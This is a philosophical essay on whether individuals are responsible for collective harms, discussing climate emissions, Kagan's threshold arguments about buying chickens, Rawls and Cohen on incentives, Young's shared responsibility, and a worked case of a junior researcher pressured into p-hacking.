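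We sometimes blame people whose acts were neither necessary nor sufficient for a harm. Suppose five people are pushing a car over a cliff with someone inside, and three would be enough. According to Sinnott-Armstrong, a sixth who joins in helps to cause the death because she intends the harm and is doing something unusual. The Sunday driver intends no harm, and driving is normal. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks the driver is more like someone who empties a quart of water into a river that is already flooding.

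These two conditions seem too narrow. If a man helped push the car only because someone paid him, he would not intend the death, but he would know about it, and most people would blame him. Whether an act is unusual also depends on what other people do, so a harmful practice would become easier to excuse as it spread.

Sinnott-Armstrong still thinks individuals have an obligation to make governments act, and he accepts that it is morally better not to waste fuel. If a bridge is unsafe, a citizen needn't fill the cracks herself, but she should press the government to repair it. He would rather see someone enjoy a Sunday drive while campaigning for a law against it than give up driving and stay out of politics. In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) limited the claim to "reasonable amounts" of greenhouse gases.

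One citizen's campaigning may seem as futile as one driver's decision not to drive. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, points out that one more signature or marcher is unlikely to change a government's decision. Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that even a small chance of changing a law is worth taking because a law affects so many people. But by the same reasoning, we also have to ask whether a single drive has a small chance of doing a lot of harm.

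### When one purchase in a thousand matters

The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks that small chances solve the whole problem. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, discusses factory-farmed chickens, on the assumption that a chicken suffers more than its buyer enjoys eating it. Suppose that a supplier orders another 1,000 chickens whenever shops have sold 1,000. Most purchases then change nothing. But a shopper who doesn't know how many others have bought one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an order for 1,000, so the expected effect of her purchase is

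1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1 chicken.

A shopper's decision whether to buy a chicken has the same expected effect whether the supplier replaces chickens individually or in bulk, because a larger order is less likely to depend on her decision but affects more chickens if it does.

In Kagan's example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Kagan adds that whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on the shopper's place in the queue. If 67 people buy a chicken, the butcher orders two crates, as he would have for 66, so none of the 67 made a difference. If exactly 50 people buy one, all 50 made a difference, because he would have ordered only one crate if any of them had stayed away. A shopper who can't predict the total still has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens. If she knew that exactly 66 others would buy one, her purchase would be harmless, and Kagan accepts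 that his argument would not condemn it.

Some harms seem to grow too gradually for this reasoning. Kagan imagines a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each controlled by a different person. Each switch adds so little current that the victim supposedly can't feel the difference. Kagan argues that this is impossible. The victim reports no pain when all the switches are off and pain when they are all on, so his report must change at some switch. At least one person therefore makes a difference the victim can feel, though nobody knows who. Nefsky doubts that this argument works for every gradual harm.

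*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* (Budolfson, 2018) raises a more practical objection. In its example, Richard prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 only if he sold more than 18,000. A buyer who applied Kagan's reasoning would assume a 1 in 5,000 chance of making Richard print another 5,000. Her real chance is close to zero, because sales never come near 18,000. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters.

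| Situation | Chance that one purchase changes the order | Size of the change | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kagan's assumption | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Moderate spare stock | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Large, reliable spare stock | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

Budolfson thinks real supply chains resemble Richard's business. Shops and wholesalers routinely have meat left over, which they may sell for dog food, and this surplus absorbs small changes in demand. Cattle ranchers base the number of animals they raise mainly on their land, finances and feed prices, so a tiny change in the price of beef hardly affects their decision.

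Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, agree that Kagan's arithmetic doesn't hold for every product, but they use market data to defend his conclusion about chickens. They cite an estimate that farms produce about 0.76 extra chickens for each extra chicken people buy. The figure is below 1 because extra demand raises the price, so some other customers buy less. A million extra purchases across the United States in a week would therefore lead to about 760,000 extra chickens.

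The expected effects of those million purchases have to add up to 760,000. If the first purchase has almost no expected effect, some of the later ones must have more than 0.76 each. An ordinary shopper has no reason to think her purchase is unusually harmless, so she should expect it to have an effect of the same order as the average. A shop employee who knows when the next order is due might have such a reason, and so does Richard's customer, who knows how far his sales are from the threshold. So Budolfson is right about T-shirts, but spare stock excuses a shopper only if she knows enough about it to tell that her purchase is safely below a threshold, and the evidence about chickens suggests that most shoppers don't know that much.

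Budolfson argues that if the Sunday drive pushed the atmosphere past some dangerous threshold, other people's emissions would have pushed it past a moment later anyway. Nefsky replies that global emissions could peak and then fall. If they peaked exactly at a threshold, one drive might make a lasting difference, though the chance of this is tiny.

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of harm. If the Sunday driver's car emits 600 grams a mile, a 25-mile drive emits 15 kilograms and does about $3 of expected harm. The models behind such estimates assume that damage rises fairly smoothly with emissions, which is part of what Budolfson disputes. But even if the models are right, many people would get more than $3 worth of pleasure from the drive. A modest petrol tax could charge them for the harm, and the expected effects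 would then give them little reason to stay at home.

### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky considers this kind of result a serious problem and illustrates it with two invented characters. Ms. Lavish heats an indoor swimming pool, drives her SUV to a shop down the street, and takes it out most Sundays for fun. Ms. Green has a tiny apartment and no air conditioning, and occasionally drives an old car to the woods to go hiking. Suppose one drive by each woman emits the same amount and gives the same pleasure. If we judge the drives by their expected effects, we have to judge them alike, so either Ms. Lavish's drive is permissible or Ms. Green's is wrong. Nefsky finds both conclusions implausible.

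Someone who judges actions by their expected effects could answer that Ms. Lavish does far more harm over a year, because she makes hundreds of such choices. That explains why her way of life is worse, but it still implies that the two drives should be judged the same.

Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, suggests giving up the assumption that an act is useless unless it makes a difference. Someone who votes in a large election usually thinks her ballot helps her candidate win, even though she doesn't expect it to decide the result, and Nefsky believes she is right. On this account, an act can help if the result is still open and may depend on how many people act in the same way. Volunteers who fill sandbags before a flood are helping even if the wall would hold with one bag fewer, but not if engineers have already closed a gate that is certain to keep the water out.

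Nefsky thinks the resulting obligation is what Kant called imperfect. It requires people to avoid flying and driving often enough, but not every time. Nefsky therefore agrees with Sinnott-Armstrong that no particular Sunday drive has to be wrong, but thinks someone who goes for one every week may be failing in a duty.

It's hard to say how often is enough. Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, cite estimates that the average person causes about 6 tonnes of emissions a year and would have to get down to about 2 by 2050 to keep warming within 2°C. An equal limit for everyone would be simple, but a nurse who lives far from any bus route would find it much harder to meet than a banker with a flat near the office. The reason to help also weakens as a person's contribution shrinks, so Nefsky's account may show that the Sunday driver has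 some reason to stay at home without showing that this reason outweighs her enjoyment.

Voiron and Puumala think philosophers may never settle whether an individual's emissions matter, and that the belief that they don't is already discouraging people from cutting their own. They argue that people who judge acts only by their consequences could therefore be justified in publicly promoting stricter principles than they privately accept. This would be risky, because people who discovered the deception might lose trust in such appeals and stop listening.

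### Just rules and just choices

If one person's restraint achieves so little, perhaps our main duties concern institutions. John Rawls gave the best-known defence of this focus in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He held that principles of justice apply first to a society's basic structure, meaning its constitution and main economic and social institutions, because these shape people's prospects from birth. One of his principles permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. He later described a division of labour in which laws and taxes keep the overall distribution fair, and individuals can pursue their own aims within the rules without having to work out how each purchase or job offer affects everybody else.

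In Rawls's theory, individuals still have a duty to comply with just institutions and to help create them where they don't exist, provided that this isn't too great a burden on them.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that a society with just rules could still be unjust if its members made selfish choices within them. He criticised the claim that high earners need low taxes as an incentive, a common defence of the British government's 1988 cut in the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 percent.

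Suppose a surgeon could earn an extra £50,000 a year by running a Saturday clinic, and the government gives the tax on this income to the poorest. She will run the clinic if the tax is 40 percent but not if it is 60 percent. The lower rate seems to satisfy Rawls's principle, since the poorest receive £20,000 instead of nothing. But they would receive £30,000 if she ran the clinic at the higher rate, and the lower rate is necessary only because she refuses to work without it. Cohen argued that if she sincerely wanted inequalities to benefit the worst-off, she could not use that principle to justify her demand.

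He compared her with a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that these parents will get their child back only if they pay, and that they should therefore pay. Both premises may be true, but the second is true only because the kidnapper has decided not to return the child without payment.

Cohen accepted that people may put their own interests first to a reasonable extent, and that someone who does especially unpleasant work may fairly ask for more pay. If the surgeon is exhausted by Friday, she has a good reason to refuse the clinic.

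Andrew Williams objected in 1998 that rules of justice must be public, so that people can check whether others are following them. Only the surgeon knows whether she is exhausted or just wants more money. A government designing taxes can't tell either, so it may have to offer her the lower rate whether or not she deserves it. But a duty can exist even if nobody can check whether it is met. For example, a person who finds cash in an empty street should still hand it in.

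Rawls is the more lenient of the two towards people who cite incentives as an excuse, but only when the rules are just. He lets a citizen who has paid her fair taxes take the best-paid job she can find. When the rules are bad, he also expects her to try to improve them.

### Blame and shared responsibility

Iris Marion Young worked out what individuals might be responsible for in such cases in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her main example is Sandy, a single mother of two who has to move because a developer has bought her building. The flats she can afford are far from her job, so she buys a car. She then finds a flat but doesn't have the three months' rent the landlord requires as a deposit, and she faces homelessness. Landlords, developers, employers and other tenants have all followed the normal rules and looked after their own interests, and nobody has broken a law or treated her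 with unusual cruelty.

Young thought that blame is the wrong response to such a case. We blame particular people for a past harm they caused, usually by breaking accepted rules. For Sandy's situation, Young proposed a forward-looking responsibility shared by everyone who takes part in the housing market. They can fulfil it only by working together to change the market's rules. A landlord who has done nothing wrong still has this responsibility, and so, to some extent, does Sandy.

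People don't all have to do the same amount. Young suggested considering their power over the process, how much they gain from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can already act together. A large clothing company can do far more about conditions in its suppliers' factories than a customer can, and a student union may be able to change what its university buys.

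Distinguishing responsibility for changing the rules from blame for the outcome helps when companies blame individuals to divert attention from regulation. A shopper can accept some responsibility for getting a bottle deposit law passed without agreeing that the litter is her fault.

Young also held that people who neglect this responsibility deserve criticism but not blame. Martha Nussbaum questioned this in her foreword to the book. If someone had a duty to act last year and did nothing, the failure is now in the past, and it is hard to see why we shouldn't blame them for it. Nussbaum's objection seems right when a person ignored a clear opportunity to help, but it is weaker when the duty was so open-ended that nobody could say what the person should have done or when.

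### "It's the incentives"

Scientists often discuss these questions when talking about p-hacking, which means analysing data in many ways until something looks statistically significant. In *No, it's not The Incentives—it's you*, the neuroscientist Yarkoni (2018) complains that colleagues who admit to such practices tend to blame the incentives and change the subject.

Yarkoni's first objection is that this excuse would cover anything. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who fabricated data for more than 50 publications, also cited the pressure to publish, and few of his colleagues accepted that as a justification. His colleagues were under similar pressure and didn't invent data, so Yarkoni infers that scientists can resist the pressure when they think something is seriously wrong.

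A 2012 survey of about 2,000 American psychologists, by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, is consistent with this account. About half admitted selectively reporting studies that worked, but fewer than 2 percent admitted falsifying data. This gap may reflect different incentives as well as conscience. A scientist caught fabricating data usually loses her career, while one caught leaving out a failed study usually suffers little. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about willpower than Yarkoni suggests.

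Yarkoni also doubts that cutting corners helps as much as people assume. He guesses that it might raise a doctoral student's chance of a permanent research post from 7 to 11 percent. Most will leave academia either way, usually for decent jobs, so they lose less by being honest than they fear. And because there are so few posts, a researcher who gets one by cutting corners takes it from someone who didn't. He compares blaming incentives to telling a traffic officer that speeding gets you home sooner. The driver may have had good reasons to speed, but still chose to do it. In a reply to a reader, he says that scientists should take some but not all of the responsibility.

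Readers of the essay raised two objections that the evidence on appeals and selection supports. One agreed that incentives excuse nobody but thought it pointless to expect a whole profession to improve just because it should. Another pointed out that incentives can fill a profession with careless people without making anyone less careful, because careless people get more of the jobs. Both objections are about what would change science, while Yarkoni is asking who is responsible for its condition, so he and both readers may be right.

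Selection causes a problem for one piece of Yarkoni's advice. He asks researchers who think the system is broken why they would want to stay in it. If the most careful ones leave, the profession becomes a little less careful on average, and so does the group that will choose the next generation. A researcher might therefore think she should stay, compromise now, and do better once she has a secure post. Yarkoni recalls at least half a dozen people who told him this was their plan, and as far as he knows none of them carried it out. This is only one man's experience, but a person who plans to change later should at least decide in advance when that will be.

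Using incentives as an excuse can also make them worse. A scientist who expects colleagues to disapprove of p-hacking has a selfish reason to avoid it. That reason disappears if colleagues blame the system instead. *Incentives are for losers* makes a related complaint, that blaming incentives implies people ought to obey them.

### A researcher and her head of department

Suppose that a researcher on a one-year contract tests a treatment and measures five outcomes, only one of which improves significantly. Her supervisor tells her to report that one and leave out the other four, and makes it clear that he won't renew her contract if she refuses. If the treatment does nothing, each outcome has a 5 percent chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one of five independent outcomes will do so is

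1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23,

so the paper would hide a 23 percent risk of a false result behind a 5 percent one. The head of department has never asked anyone to leave out results. But she decides whom to hire by counting papers in prestigious journals, which is why the supervisor wants this one.

If the researcher refused, she would lose her income and possibly her career. Such threats do occur. A junior scientist who commented on Yarkoni's essay reported getting into trouble for resisting instructions to p-hack. Most people would judge her less harshly for giving in than they would a professor with a permanent post who did the same thing unprompted. But the threat excuses only what she couldn't avoid without losing more than she could bear. She could ask to list the other outcomes in an appendix, have her name taken off the paper, or seek advice from someone outside the department. The threat excuses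 less if she tries none of these, or if the false result could lead doctors to give patients a useless drug.

To change the hiring criteria, the head of department would have to argue with some colleagues and spend more time reading applications. She would also achieve more than the junior researcher, who can correct one paper. If 200 people apply to her department each year and a tenth of them respond by reporting all their results, 20 researchers will have changed their practice. The head can't escape blame by saying that she never told anybody to hide results, because she knows what her criteria reward. If she had inherited the criteria last week, she would have done nothing blameworthy yet, but in Young's terms she would already have a large share of the responsibility for changing them.

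The department head's power is limited too. The same junior scientist wrote that funders gave no credit for sharing data, while the number of papers and the prestige of the journals determined 50 to 85 percent of a fellowship application's score. If the university's income depends on such scores, a department that ignored them could lose money and staff. The head therefore has part of the same excuse as the junior researcher, and the funder bears more of the responsibility. She can still reward complete reporting when two candidates are otherwise close, and she can publicly tell the funder what effects its scoring has.

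The supervisor may also say that if the researcher refuses, he'll get someone else to write the paper. If there is a 90 percent chance that he would succeed, her refusal prevents only a tenth of the expected harm. This weakens her reason to refuse if only the result matters. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he turns it down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought that a theory on which George should simply accept had missed something, because it matters to George what he himself does with his life.

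Katz similarly argues that a purchase can contribute to a harm even when so many other people are buying that the harm would happen without it. In the same way, if a colleague would write the misleading paper in her place, the researcher may do less good by refusing, but she still misleads its readers if she writes it.

The excuse is strongest when refusing would require a great sacrifice and achieve nothing. Budolfson defends the principle that nobody has to do something they know to be both burdensome and futile. The junior researcher comes close to meeting both conditions if her supervisor can replace her and she has no other way to object. The Sunday driver's staying at home may be futile, but it would burden her very little. The head of department meets neither condition. If the researcher gives in, keeps her job and later runs a department, she won't be able to use the excuse for the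 criteria she sets there.
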